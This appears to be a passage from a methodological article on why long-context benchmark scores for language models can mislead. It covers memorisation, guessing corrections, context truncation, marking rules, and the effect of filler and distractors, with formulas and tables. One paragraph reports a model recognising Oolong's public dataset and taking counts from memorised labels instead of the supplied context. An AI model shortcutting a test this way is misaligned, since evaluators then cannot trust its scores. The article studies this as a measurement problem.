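All ten curves fall, but most of these models could not fit the longer contexts in their windows. Five have windows too small for even the shortest English contexts, the four with 32,000-token windows can hold only the 16k level in English, and no model can hold the 256k level. When a context didn't fit, Yuan and colleagues cut out its middle, which sometimes removed the evidence.

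Yi-6B-200k is the exception, because its window can hold complete contexts up to the 128k level. Its score fell 40% over that range, from 13.7 to 8.2. Its low starting score has a different cause. At 16k, Yi scored 39.56 on an English dataset of questions about single documents, close to the 41.82 of ChatGLM3-6B-32k, but it scored 1.05 on a Chinese dataset of the same type, where ChatGLM3-6B-32k scored 51.21. Yi was also the only one of the ten models without extra training in following instructions.

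The averages weight every dataset equally, regardless of how many questions it has. The two needle tests have one question each but carry two elevenths of the weight in every average in the table. At 16k, ChatGLM3-6B-32k scored 91.5 on the English needle test and 0 on the Chinese one, so a single English question accounted for 8.3 of the model's 30.7 points.

The 2025 revision covers 15 models. It drops Llama2-7B-32k-Instruct and adds six, while the scores of ChatGLM3-6B-32k and Yi-6B-200k are unchanged. It also moves one dataset from the questions that need several pieces of evidence to those that need only one, so averages by question type are not comparable between the two versions. The stated source of the filler in the Chinese needle test has changed from the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* to *Journey to the West*. But ChatGLM3-6B-32k has the same scores on that test at all five levels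 in both versions, so this is probably a corrected description and not new data.

Qwen2.5-72B is among the strongest of the added models. Its average score across 11 datasets falls only from 42.4 at 16k to 39.0 at 64k, lengths at which the complete text fits in its context window. The average then falls to 35.1 at 128k, where the English contexts no longer fit, and to 22.7 at 256k.

Published LV-Eval scores seem to stop at models from 2024. Sheng and colleagues used some of its datasets in 2025, but only with three small models that have context windows of 8,000 tokens or fewer. Their method gives the model only the most relevant chunks of a context, so the model never reads the full text. Loom-Scope reran the benchmark on Llama2-7B-32k-Instruct, a 2023 model, and got within 0.4 points of the published average at every level. The scores are therefore reproducible, but they are little evidence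 of how current models would perform. In *LEAPS*, which tested 30 models on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, scores on recall tasks were close to the maximum and fell relatively little with length.

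## How do we know the model answered from the context?

A length curve is too flat when the model can answer some questions without reading the context. The model may have learned the fact in training, or it may pick the right option by luck. The clock question avoids this problem because Varnby and Marta Lind do not exist. Most of LV-Eval's questions come from public question sets, which a model may have seen in training.

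### Correcting for guesses

Let r(L) be the share of questions that a model answers by reading the context at length L, and let g be the probability that it gets any other question right anyway. Then:

score(L) = r(L) + (1 − r(L)) × g

Solving for r gives:

r(L) = (score(L) − g) / (1 − g)

On four-option questions, random guessing is right with probability g = 0.25. A score of 0.70 means the share of questions answered from the context is r = (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. Out of 100 questions, the model found the answers to 60 in the context and guessed on the other 40, getting 10 of those right.

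Let r be the fraction of questions the model answers correctly from the context, and g its chance of getting the others right. If g is the same at every length, a drop in r lowers the score by only (1 − g) times as much, which flattens the curve. Suppose r falls from 0.90 to 0.30. With guessing on four-option questions, g is 0.25 and the score falls from 0.925 to 0.475, which is 45 points instead of 60. If the model also knows some answers, so that g is 0.50, the score falls only 30 points, from 0.95 to 0.65.

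*CLADE* (2026) applies the same correction to a small model that had to pick the disease a drug treats from five options, with no text to read. It was right 25.1% of the time on facts missing from the drug's Wikipedia article. Random guessing would score 20%, so the model recalled only about 6% of these facts.

Chance is too low a value for g when a model may have memorised some answers. The tester can instead ask every question with no context at all and use that no-context score. Xia also replaces the perfect score of 1 in the formula with the base score, because a model may fail some questions even when it sees only the evidence:

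recovered share = (long-context score − no-context score) / (base score − no-context score)

Suppose two models both score 0.60 on long contexts and 0.90 on the evidence alone. If the first scores 0.10 with no context, it recovers 0.50 / 0.80, or 63%, of the improvement possible with the evidence. If the second scores 0.50 with no context, it recovers only 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. The ratio is meaningless if the evidence alone doesn't improve on the no-context score, and negative if the model scores lower with the long context than with no context.

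### LV-Eval's scores with no context

Yuan and colleagues tested their keyword replacement on hotpotwikiqa-mixup, whose 124 questions come from two public question sets based on Wikipedia. They asked five models the questions with no context, first as written and then with the keywords replaced. The table compares these scores with the models' scores on the questions with replaced keywords at the shortest and longest context lengths.

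| Model | No context, original | No context, replaced | 16k context, replaced | 256k context, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-200k | 16.11 | 6.06 | 23.55 | 2.01 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 12.24 | 4.96 | 16.98 | 6.68 |
| LongChat-7B-32k | 8.20 | 3.84 | 11.57 | 2.37 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 3.52 | 2.43 | 3.99 | 0.75 |
| Llama2-7B-32k-Instruct | 2.48 | 0.76 | 3.54 | 1.62 |

Replacement cut the no-context score by more than half for four of the five models. No score fell to zero, probably because a model can still guess some answers from the wording of the question and the marking gives partial credit.

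With a 256k context, Yi scored 2.01, a third of its score with no context. LongChat and Llama2-7B-Chat also did worse with the longest context than with none. Yi's gap is about four points on 124 questions, or about five fully correct answers, so chance may account for part of it. None of these models could take in the whole 256k context, so the evidence was often missing. But missing evidence alone should only lower a model's score to its no-context level, so the filler probably also did some harm, for example by supplying wrong names.

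When the contexts contained the distractors that Yuan and colleagues added, replacement lowered ChatGLM3's score by 10.1 points at 16k and 4.2 at 256k, although they describe the effect of replacement as fairly consistent across lengths.

### Flat curves on the needle tests

The clearest sign of memorised answers comes from LV-Eval's two needle tests. Yuan and colleagues also ran these tests without added distractors, both with and without keyword replacement.

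| Model and test | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B-32k, English, original | 65.5 | 71.4 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 85.8 |
| LongChat-7B-32k, English, replaced | 42.3 | 29.8 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k, Chinese, original | 63.2 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 63.0 | 58.2 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k, Chinese, replaced | 91.8 | 78.0 | 41.0 | 17.2 | 8.5 |

LongChat scored 85.75 at 256,000 words. Its window of 32,000 tokens holds only about a tenth of that context, so it cannot have read most of the text. If r was at most 0.10, the formula gives a g of at least 0.84. Without the replaced version, a tester could have concluded that LongChat reads 256,000 words better than it reads 16,000.

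ChatGLM3's scores show that memorisation can differ between two versions of a test. They barely changed with context length on the original Chinese test. On the original English test they fell from 100 at 16k to 13.0 at 256k, roughly in line with the share of the text the model could process.

### When the guessing rate changes with length

The correction assumes that g is the same at every length, but adding text can change how often a model uses what it knows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names the director of *The Dark Knight* and is then asked again after an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. It cites a 2024 study in which six models disregarded the answers they had learned in over 60% of such cases. Training can contribute to this. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that its model relied too heavily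 on supplied documents when its artificial long-context training data consisted only of questions about documents.

If context suppresses memorised answers, the no-context score overstates g and the corrected r is too low. Context can also have the opposite effect. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) asked two small open models questions that they could answer from memory, and added only irrelevant text. As the text grew longer, the models ignored it more and answered from memory.

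Suppose the share of questions a model answers from the context, r, falls from 0.90 to 0.50 between the shortest and longest contexts, while its chance of answering the rest correctly without the context, g, rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The score at the longest length is then r + (1 − r)g = 0.70. A tester who uses g = 0.20 at every length calculates r = 0.63 there and underestimates the loss. It is better to measure g separately at each length by asking every question with the evidence removed and the filler left in.

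Guesses can also shift towards one answer. In FLenQA, half of the correct answers are "true" and half "false", but Levy and colleagues found that some models increasingly favoured "false" as the contexts grew. On a balanced set, a model that always answers "false" still scores 50%. On a set where 70% of the correct answers are "false", it would score 70% without using the context. A tester who assumed g = 0.50 would then calculate that it had read 40% of the answers from the context.

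FLenQA's average accuracy fell from 0.92 on the shortest contexts to 0.68 at 3,000 tokens. With g = 0.50, r falls from 0.84 to 0.36, twice the drop in accuracy. But some replies gave neither answer, and a model that declines to answer can't be right by luck, so the true r at 3,000 tokens could be anywhere between 0.36 and 0.68.

### Rewriting the facts

The public question sets behind hotpotwikiqa-mixup are even less reliable for testing whether newer models answer from the context. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine models questions from these sets without any context. GPT-4o gave exactly the right answer to 41% of the HotpotQA questions and 35% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) also reports that every model it tested scored above zero without context, though adding the supporting documents raised scores substantially.

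Fang and colleagues also replace facts, but with less manual work. They use a reasoning model to find the passages that a question depends on, have several false versions written, and choose the one that conflicts most with what a model expects. In one example, Dubai becomes Mars. On HotpotQA, all eleven models scored lower after the rewriting, and GPT-4o fell from 69% to 45%. On MuSiQue, where models had answered far fewer questions from memory, five of the eleven scored higher, one of them by 10 points, and five scored lower.

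Memorisation does not explain the whole drop on HotpotQA. Fang and colleagues also replaced the answers with random alternatives, which should make a memorised answer just as wrong. GPT-4o scored 49% and Claude 3 Haiku 43% on that version, compared with 45% and 33% when the replacements were chosen to conflict. The stronger contradiction seems to have made the text harder to use.

Models can rely more on memorised answers as the context gets longer. Fu and colleagues gave each model contexts that either agreed or disagreed with an answer it had learned, and varied only the amount of irrelevant text. The models did worse when the context disagreed, and the gap widened with length, to as much as 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B. A length curve can therefore be too flat if the model has memorised the answers, and too steep if the questions were rewritten to contradict them. Replacing an obscure name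 should conflict less with what a model has learned than moving a famous building to another planet.

### Dropping questions that a model can already answer

For the two question-answering tasks in 100-LongBench, Yang and colleagues first ask each question with no context. If the response scores above a threshold, they take this as a sign of prior knowledge and remove the question rather than changing the facts. Their main text doesn't specify the threshold or whether they filter the questions separately for each model.

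Removing the questions each model can answer without the context makes it harder to compare models. Suppose model A can answer 40 of 100 questions without the context and model B can answer 10. A would then be tested on 60 questions and B on 90. A's remaining questions are probably about more obscure facts, so a difference between the two scores could come from the questions. Each model's length curve is still sound, because its questions are the same at every length. Fu and colleagues accept this limitation and use a separate set of 300 examples for each model, since the models can answer different questions without the context.

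With a shared filter, the tester drops every question that either model can answer without the context, which leaves between 50 and 60 questions. Each additional model can shrink the set further, and a model released later may be able to answer some of the remaining questions without the context. Qin and colleagues screened their questions with one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then tested four others. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee every model needs the context. *RECON* (2026) used three screening models and dropped 190 of 1,604 questions because more than one of the models had answered them correctly.

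Filtering can also remove many of a new benchmark's candidate questions. *XL-DocBench* (2026), which asks questions about documents averaging about 300 pages, kept 1,519 of 3,550 candidates. The no-context filter rejected more candidates than any other check. It also removed questions whose wording or document details gave the answer away.

A model can still guess correctly after filtering. Suppose a model knows none of the answers to 400 four-option questions. It gets about 100 right by luck, and the filter drops them. If it then guesses afresh on the remaining 300, it gets about 75 right, so g is still 0.25. The screening run's no-context score on those 300 questions would be zero, which is far too low an estimate of g. *RECON* warns of this bias in the scores of its own screening models.

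### Invented and freshly generated facts

Questions about recent events seem safer, but only until developers train new models. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on weekly news quizzes with no articles to read. Its accuracy dropped sharply for news from around March 2023, several months before OpenAI's stated training cutoff. On later news it still beat the 25% expected from chance, probably because common sense rules out some options. So g can be above chance even for events that a model has never seen.

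To keep models from answering from memory, Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 15 series of news events, with fictional people and organisations, and write 1,800 articles about them. They checked the names against Wikipedia. To keep the plots from copying real events, they had GPT-4o propose several incompatible continuations at each step and picked one at random. They also asked some questions with a necessary article missing, so the correct choice was "unanswerable". A model that picks a substantive answer anyway is guessing or using a shortcut, and the models they tested often did so.

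Invented facts can still leak once a benchmark is public, because developers may train later models on it. The surest protection is to generate new facts for each test, so Levy and colleagues released the program that creates FLenQA's questions. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) recommend the same in *LCM* after a problem with Oolong, the benchmark that asks models to count labels in long lists. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 in two coding agents, Claude Code and their own Volt. On one task with a 131,000-token context, the model wrote that it had recognised the public dataset behind the list and matched all 3,182 entries to their known labels. It then took the count from those labels.

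Ehrlich and Blackman excluded every task where the model's written reasoning showed such recognition. Claude Code's average fell from 72.0 to 70.3, and Volt's rose from 74.3 to 74.8. The changes are small, but the model relied on this shortcut more at longer contexts, where it distorts a length curve most. The model running without an agent had no written reasoning to inspect, so its scores may still include memorised answers.

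### Marking that gives credit for wrong answers

A lenient marking rule can flatten a curve even when the model has memorised nothing. Many benchmarks mark short written answers with F1, which combines the share of the reply's words found in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words found in the reply. Yuan and colleagues use the reference "Attention is all you need" as an example. The reply "CNN is all you need" names the wrong thing but gets an F1 of 0.80 because it shares four of the five words, while "Attention matters", which names the right thing, gets 0.29.

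Most of LV-Eval's datasets are scored in two stages. Annotators pick out the keywords in each reference answer, and a reply scores zero unless it contains more than 40% of them in English datasets or 20% in Chinese ones. A reply that passes gets an F1 score calculated without common words such as "the" and "of".

Yuan and colleagues show the effect with ChatGLM3's answers on cmrc-mixup, a Chinese dataset. At 256k, the model scored 26.43 under plain F1, about twice the percentage of the text it could see. Adding the keyword stage lowered this to 15.45, and also ignoring common words lowered it further to 8.38. At 16k, the full method lowered the score from 66.49 to 51.21. The model therefore kept 40% of its 16k score at 256k under plain F1, but only 16% under the full method.

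The thresholds have a drawback. A reply with one of four keywords scores zero in an English dataset but can earn credit in a Chinese one. If a model's answers become less complete as the context grows, its English score can drop suddenly when they fall below the threshold, even if they are only slightly worse than before.

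## What happens when part of the context is cut?

A model can also fail because the evidence was cut from the text it receives. When a context is too long for the model's window, testers may cut it to fit, which lowers scores at the longest levels and makes length look more harmful than it is. Testers may also cut a long text to make shorter versions, which lowers scores at the shortest levels and makes length look less harmful than it is, or even helpful.

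### Contexts longer than the window

When an LV-Eval context didn't fit a model's window, Yuan and colleagues cut out the middle and joined the beginning to the end to keep the instructions intact.

Let W be the window and L the length of a context that exceeds it, both in tokens. After the cut, the model receives roughly the first W/2 tokens and the last W/2. If the evidence is short and equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it survives is:

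share of contexts that still contain the evidence = W / L

A model with a 32,000-token window receives the evidence in a quarter of 128,000-token contexts. If it answers correctly whenever it receives the evidence and never otherwise, it scores 25%.

LV-Eval's English needle test nearly meets these conditions because it places the fact at 200 evenly spaced positions. The table compares the ceiling, calculated from the nominal sizes, with the scores of ChatGLM3-6B-32k, a 2023 model with a window of 32,000 tokens.

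| | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (W/L, at most 100) | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Score without added distractors or replaced keywords | 100 | 98.5 | 49.5 | 25 | 13 |
| Score with both | 91.5 | 89 | 46 | 24 | 12.5 |

In the plain version, ChatGLM3's score is never more than 1.5 points from the ceiling. It found practically every fact that was still in its input, so its fall from 100 to 13 doesn't show that it can't cope with long texts. From 64k upwards, its input was always about 32,000 tokens, so these levels don't test longer reading. Memorised answers can't explain why the scores are so close to the ceiling, since the scores were identical when Yuan and colleagues replaced the keywords but added no distractors.

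Scores on the harder version also fall as more of the context is cut. If the plain version's scores measure how often the fact survived the cut, ChatGLM3 found 91.5% of the surviving facts at 16k and about 96% at 256k, while its overall score fell by 79 points. The share it found may have risen slightly because the cut removes distractors as well as evidence.

The close match is a little surprising, because LV-Eval's levels are in words and the window is in tokens. At The Decoder's ratio of 1.28 tokens per word, ChatGLM3 could have seen only 78%, 39%, 20% and 10% of the contexts from 32k upwards, and it scored higher than that at every level. The contexts in this dataset are therefore probably closer to one token per counted word, perhaps partly because Yuan and colleagues include punctuation marks in their counts. The 98.5% at 32k fits a ratio of about one, because LV-Eval's code reserves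 500 tokens for the answer, which leaves 31,500, or 98.4% of 32,000.

Two stronger models from 2024, with windows of 128,000 tokens, show the same effect one step later, when the context grows from 128k to 256k and about half the text no longer fits. On the harder version, Qwen2.5-72B fell from 88.0 to 52.5 and Llama-3.1-70B from 81.9 to 48.0.

On other tasks, guesses and memorised answers can lift the score above the ceiling set by the share of contexts that still contain the evidence. With four-option questions, a model that sees the evidence in a quarter of the contexts, gets 90% of those right and guesses on the rest scores 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.41, compared with a ceiling of 0.25. Questions that need several passages lose more, because every passage must survive the cut. If two passages lie at independent random positions, the probability that both survive is the square of the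 fraction of text that fits, which is 25% when half the text fits and about 6% when a quarter does. The same cut can therefore make multi-passage questions seem much more sensitive to length than single-passage ones.

### How newer benchmarks handle overflow

Cutting the middle is still common. In *LooGLE v2*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models with context windows of 32,000 to 1 million tokens on legal, financial, gaming and programming texts of 16,000 to 2 million tokens. They cut the middle because earlier research had found that models use information there less reliably than at the ends. Arjmandi objects that information can matter even if it is hard to use. The *LooGLE v2* results support this objection, since scores rose steadily as models received more of the middle.

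Cutting the context also affects comparisons between models. The texts in LooGLE v2 average about 250,000 tokens, so DeepSeek-R1, with a window of 64,000, could read only about a quarter of a text of average length. It scored 41.9% overall, while GPT-4.1, with a window of 1 million, scored 59.2%. Some of that gap probably comes from missing text, but we can't work out how much from the two averages. He and colleagues also tried giving models only the passages picked out by a search system. This generally lowered scores, except on texts above 256,000 tokens when the models got many passages. The researchers think cutting out the middle of those texts had removed critical information.

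A model can't use its whole advertised window for the input, because its answer has to fit too. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cuts the middle of a text until the rest fits in the window minus the space reserved for the output. When models reasoned before answering, this space was 32,000 tokens for those that support a 256,000-token context and 8,000 for the others. A model with a 128,000-token window, like 25 of the 46 compared, could therefore read at most 120,000 tokens, which is less than half of a context at the 256,000-token level. When models answered directly, the space was only 1,000 tokens, so the same model could read more of a long document.

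Gemini 2.5 Pro's window of 1 million tokens could hold every document, and the model scored 74.5 at the 8,000-token level and 71.8 at the 256,000-token level. Most other models' scores fell as length increased. The questions differ between levels, so the comparison is not clean, but it is consistent with part of the other models' decline coming from having their context cut.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also reserves space for the output and acknowledges that its policy "implicitly penalizes models with shorter context windows". This penalty makes sense for someone choosing a model, because a user whose report exceeds the window has to leave something out. It makes less sense in a test of whether a model reads long texts worse than short ones.

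Leaving out everything that overflows the context window can create a different bias. *K-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on scientific requests, and the agents added to their own contexts as they worked. Of 1,602 runs, 224 hit a context window limit, and none of those counted as a success. Two models overflowed or otherwise broke off in more than half their runs, so dropping the incomplete runs would have raised the scores of some of the weakest systems. The advertised window size was also a poor predictor of which models would finish their runs. Two models with the same window of 1,048,576 tokens had incomplete runs 0% and 52.8% of the time.

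In a fixed-question test, the tester can safely leave out a whole length level that doesn't fit, because the other levels still contain the same questions. Leaving out only the individual contexts that overflow is riskier, because the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set. This could happen in LV-Eval, whose contexts vary in length within a level.

### Short versions made from long ones

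Suppose a tester has a 32,000-token context for the clock question and wants an 8,000-token version. The easiest method is to delete the middle three-quarters. If the paragraph about Marta Lind is equally likely to be anywhere in the context, it survives only about a quarter of the time, so the model does worse on the short version.

Arjmandi's comparison of deleting the middle with deleting only filler shows how much cutting the context can distort the results. The August 2026 study used the same samples throughout and kept 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of each context. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on four benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 on two of them.

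Deleting only filler requires deciding which text is evidence. For BABILong, Arjmandi used a program to find the fact sentences by their small vocabulary of names, places and objects, then kept all of them and shortened the book text between them evenly. In MRCR v2, the user makes the same request several times in a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. Arjmandi kept the repeated requests, their replies, the opening message and the final question. In GraphWalks, only irrelevant links counted as filler. The fourth benchmark, Oolong, has no filler, so it served as a control.

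The table shows how much each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when the context was cut to 25%. The first figure in each cell is for deleting the middle, and the second is for deleting only filler.

| Benchmark (samples) | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong (240) | −0.138 / +0.083 | −0.175 / +0.104 | −0.433 / +0.008 | −0.613 / +0.017 |
| GraphWalks (50) | −0.352 / +0.083 | −0.427 / 0.000 | −0.407 / −0.041 | −0.397 / +0.040 |
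| MRCR v2 (50) | −0.088 / +0.198 | −0.655 / −0.112 | −0.565 / −0.060 | not tested |
| Oolong (110) | −0.055 / −0.045 | 0.000 / +0.018 | −0.045 / +0.027 | not tested |

On BABILong and GraphWalks, deleting the middle of the context lowered every model's score by more than chance would explain. Deleting only filler did not significantly lower any score, and it raised Haiku's and Sonnet's scores on BABILong. Whether a shorter context helps or hurts can therefore depend on which part is cut.

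GPT-5.5 lost 0.613 on BABILong, the most of the four models. It scored 0.921 on the full contexts and 0.308 after the cut, while Haiku went from 0.196 to 0.058, so both kept about a third of their score. GPT-5.5 lost more than Haiku because it had more correct answers to lose when the cut removed the facts. The size of its loss doesn't mean that it copes worst with short contexts.

Arjmandi also checked how often the evidence survived when the middle was missing:

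| Evidence intact after deleting the middle | 75% kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | 7.9% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| GraphWalks | 38% | 24% | 26% |
| MRCR v2 | 74% | 52% | 26% |

The MRCR v2 figures almost exactly match the W/L rule's predictions, with the retained length in place of the window. BABILong's are far lower because its facts are scattered through the text, and a sample counts as intact only if all of them remain. This criterion overstates how many questions became unanswerable, since some need only one of the facts. GPT-5.5 still answered 31% of the questions correctly at 25% retention, probably by using the facts that remained and partly by guessing among six possible places.

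Sonnet's result on MRCR v2 is an exception to the general pattern. Its score fell by 0.112, a statistically significant loss, even though the shortened context kept all the requests and replies. Arjmandi attributes the loss to conversational context that the definition of the evidence didn't capture. If that is right, some of what looked like filler was useful to the model. Opus's loss of 0.060 could be due to chance.

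The study has a single author, and all four benchmarks are artificial and in English. The BABILong samples are short, with a median input of about 7,000 tokens, and come from versions with 0, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens of context. A quarter of them have no filler, so deleting "only filler" left them unchanged even at a nominal retention of 25%, which dilutes any gain from shorter contexts. The median inputs for MRCR v2 and GraphWalks were longer, at about 50,000 and 68,000 tokens, but each benchmark had only 50 samples. The findings provide little evidence about contexts of several hundred thousand tokens.

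Arjmandi also says Opus is at its ceiling on BABILong, which is hard to accept when its score is about 0.72. On one of the harder tasks, Opus scored 0.40 with 32,000 tokens and 0.35 after Arjmandi deleted three-quarters of the text but none of the facts. About 8,000 tokens remained, so a lot of filler could still have interfered.

### Checking what the model received

A tester should report which length levels fit each model's window and confirm that the evidence is present at every level. To check the fit, the tester has to count the context's tokens with the model's own tokenizer, then add the question, the instructions and the space for the answer. A model with a 32,000-token window can't fit a 32,000-token context about Varnby, because the question and answer need room as well. Larger windows have made this problem rarer, but some of LV-Eval's longest contexts still exceed 262,144 tokens,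 the smallest window among the models in *K-Bench*.

A program can check that the evidence is still present by searching the final input for the required passages after all cutting and replacement. LV-Eval's method of adding filler to the evidence makes this easy for contexts that fit. Shortening a real document is harder, because someone first has to identify everything the answer depends on.

If a tester runs a level that doesn't fit, the share of contexts that still contain the evidence should be reported with the score. Suppose the 32,000-token model answers 90% of 400 Varnby questions correctly at 8,000 tokens and 23% at 128,000. After the cut, 100 of the longer contexts still contain the evidence. The model answers 90 of those questions correctly, plus two of the other 300. Its accuracy with the evidence present is still 90%, so the cut accounts for the 67-point drop. But that 90% isn't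 a score for 128,000 tokens, because the model never read more than 32,000. Its length curve has to stop at 8,000 tokens, the longest level that fits.

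## Does it matter what the filler is and where the evidence sits?

Two contexts of the same length can differ considerably in difficulty, even when both contain the evidence and fit in the model's window. The paragraph about Marta Lind might be in 8,000 tokens of recipes or in 8,000 tokens about other clock repairers, and it might come first, last or in the middle. Researchers have varied the filler and the position of the evidence while keeping the questions fixed, and some of the results surprised them.

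### Repeated evidence, similar text and books

Levy and colleagues varied both the filler and the position of the evidence in FLenQA. The dataset has three tasks of 100 questions each, and every question depends on two facts. One task is the age comparison involving Julie Baker. In another, one fact places a person in a room and the other describes the room, and the model must decide whether the person is in, for example, a marble-floored room. In the third, the model is given two facts and a rule, such as "If X is big and X is good then X is tall", and must decide whether a statement follows.

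GPT-4 expanded each fact into a paragraph of about 125 tokens, so the evidence alone takes up about 250 tokens. Levy and colleagues then lengthened the contexts to about 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens with three kinds of filler:

- copies of the two evidence paragraphs, repeated in turn
- paragraphs from other questions in the same task, which are distractors about other people
- a continuous passage from a book, which is neutral filler

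With both the distractors and the book text, they also tried placing the evidence paragraphs together at the start, in the middle or at the end, or scattered at random points.

The fall in accuracy from 0.92 to 0.68 is an average over five models from 2023. Accuracy fell wherever the evidence was, including at the end, where a longer context doesn't move it further from the question. Most models did better when the two paragraphs of evidence were next to each other. Models lost some accuracy even when the filler was repeated evidence, which left them nothing to search for and no irrelevant text to ignore. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less with this filler than with irrelevant text.

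Book text lowered most models' scores more than distractors did, although Levy and colleagues had expected it to be easier to ignore. This is possibly because their distractors were weak. A paragraph saying that one person is younger than another looks like the evidence, but it is easy to rule out when the question names neither person.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering usually raised accuracy, but by about the same amount at every length, so accuracy still fell as contexts grew. Only GPT-4 gained more on longer contexts, and Gemini Pro did worse with step-by-step reasoning when the contexts were long. In their written reasoning, the models more often failed to copy out both of the facts they needed as contexts grew, and some gave the answer before the reasons. The odds of a wrong answer were about three times as high when a model failed to copy out both facts, and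 3.6 times as high when it gave the answer first.

Newer models do much better. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested five on the 3,000-token contexts. Two conventional models, Phi-4 and GPT-4o, scored 82.0% and 90.8%. Three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, scored between 96.8% and 97.9%. All five lost some accuracy as the contexts grew, but the reasoning models lost less. The placement of the evidence didn't affect the reasoning models, while the conventional models did much worse when the two facts were apart. With scores this high, FLenQA no longer separates strong models at its original lengths.

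### Distractors

The distractors in Chroma's *Context Rot* are much more similar to the evidence. Hong and colleagues published the report in July 2025. Chroma sells a database for retrieving relevant passages, so findings that models handle long contexts badly help its business. But it released the code, so others can repeat the tests.

The main experiments cover 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight context lengths and with the evidence at 11 positions. They took 194,480 model calls but used only two questions. One is about writing advice and was written for Paul Graham's essays, and the other is about search software and was written for a collection of research papers.

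The first question is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the answer in the evidence is to write every week. Hong and colleagues wrote four distractors, each with one detail wrong: the best advice from a college professor, the worst advice from the college classmate, the best advice from a high school classmate, and advice from the college classmate that the writer no longer believes in.

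One distractor lowered scores, and all four together lowered them further. Some distractors lowered scores more than others, and these differences grew as the context got longer. Two of the four appeared most often in the wrong answers. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer. A score that counts both as errors hides this difference, which would matter to someone relying on the answers.

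LV-Eval allows a similar comparison because Yuan and colleagues ran some of its datasets with and without the distractors that GPT-4 drafted. The table gives ChatGLM3-6B-32k's scores with the original keywords on multifieldqa-en-mixup, a set of 101 questions about single documents.

| | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without added distractors | 41.46 | 24.29 | 14.32 | 10.31 | 6.24 |
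| With added distractors | 31.97 | 19.80 | 14.12 | 10.54 | 6.40 |

At 16k, the distractors lowered ChatGLM3's score by 9.49 points and the other five models' scores by 0.47 to 4.89 points. The weaker models started with lower scores, so these losses don't really support Yuan and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models may be more easily confused. ChatGLM3 lost 23% of its score, compared with 34% for Llama2-7B-32k-Instruct, 28% for Yi-6B-200k and 24% for LongChat-7B-32k. Only the two weakest models, which scored below 10 without distractors, lost a much smaller share.

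The loss disappears from 64k upwards, whereas in Chroma's tests the harm from distractors grew with length. Yuan and colleagues say the loss disappears because ChatGLM3's window couldn't hold the longer contexts, so cutting them often removed the distractors, and because its scores were by then too low to fall much further. Chroma kept each model within its window. The 16k result is therefore more informative about distractors, while the rest of the table mostly reflects missing text.

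The effect also depends on the dataset. On hotpotwikiqa-mixup, the same model lost only 1.4 points at 16k and gained 2.8 at 32k. On LV-Eval's Chinese needle test, it scored 91.8 at 16k with only the keywords replaced, and 0 with distractors added as well. That test has a single question, so a few confusing sentences decided the result for all 200 contexts.

### Evidence that shares no words with the question

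A model can pass the original needle test by matching words that the question and the evidence share. Matching words helps much less with the clock question if the paragraph says only that Marta Lind got the hands above the council chamber moving again.

*NOLIMA* (2025) is a needle test that minimizes the word overlap between question and evidence. One of its questions is "Which character has been to Helsinki?", and the evidence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Hong and colleagues object that 72.4% of the question-evidence pairs need such outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests two abilities at once. This matters less for a length curve, because a model that doesn't know where the museum is will normally fail at every length.

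*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports large drops for two small models on *NOLIMA* as the context grows. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On another question-answering task over the same lengths, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%.

Hong and colleagues varied how closely the evidence matched the question by degrees, rather than sharply dividing matching from non-matching words. They wrote eight versions of the evidence for each of their two questions and measured how close each was to the question in meaning, using five embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, the versions ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essay question and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the one about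 research papers. The steeper losses on the less similar versions came from this experiment.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested newer models on a version of *NOLIMA* with contexts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. The longest are about 240,000 tokens, estimated from the ratio of characters to tokens in their news articles. They asked a direct and an indirect question about each piece of evidence. If the text says that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years, the direct question asks which character cannot eat fish-based meals. The indirect question asks who cannot eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade contains fish. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models gave only an answer.

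| | Direct question, 10,000 characters | Direct question, 1 million | Indirect question, 10,000 characters | Indirect question, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
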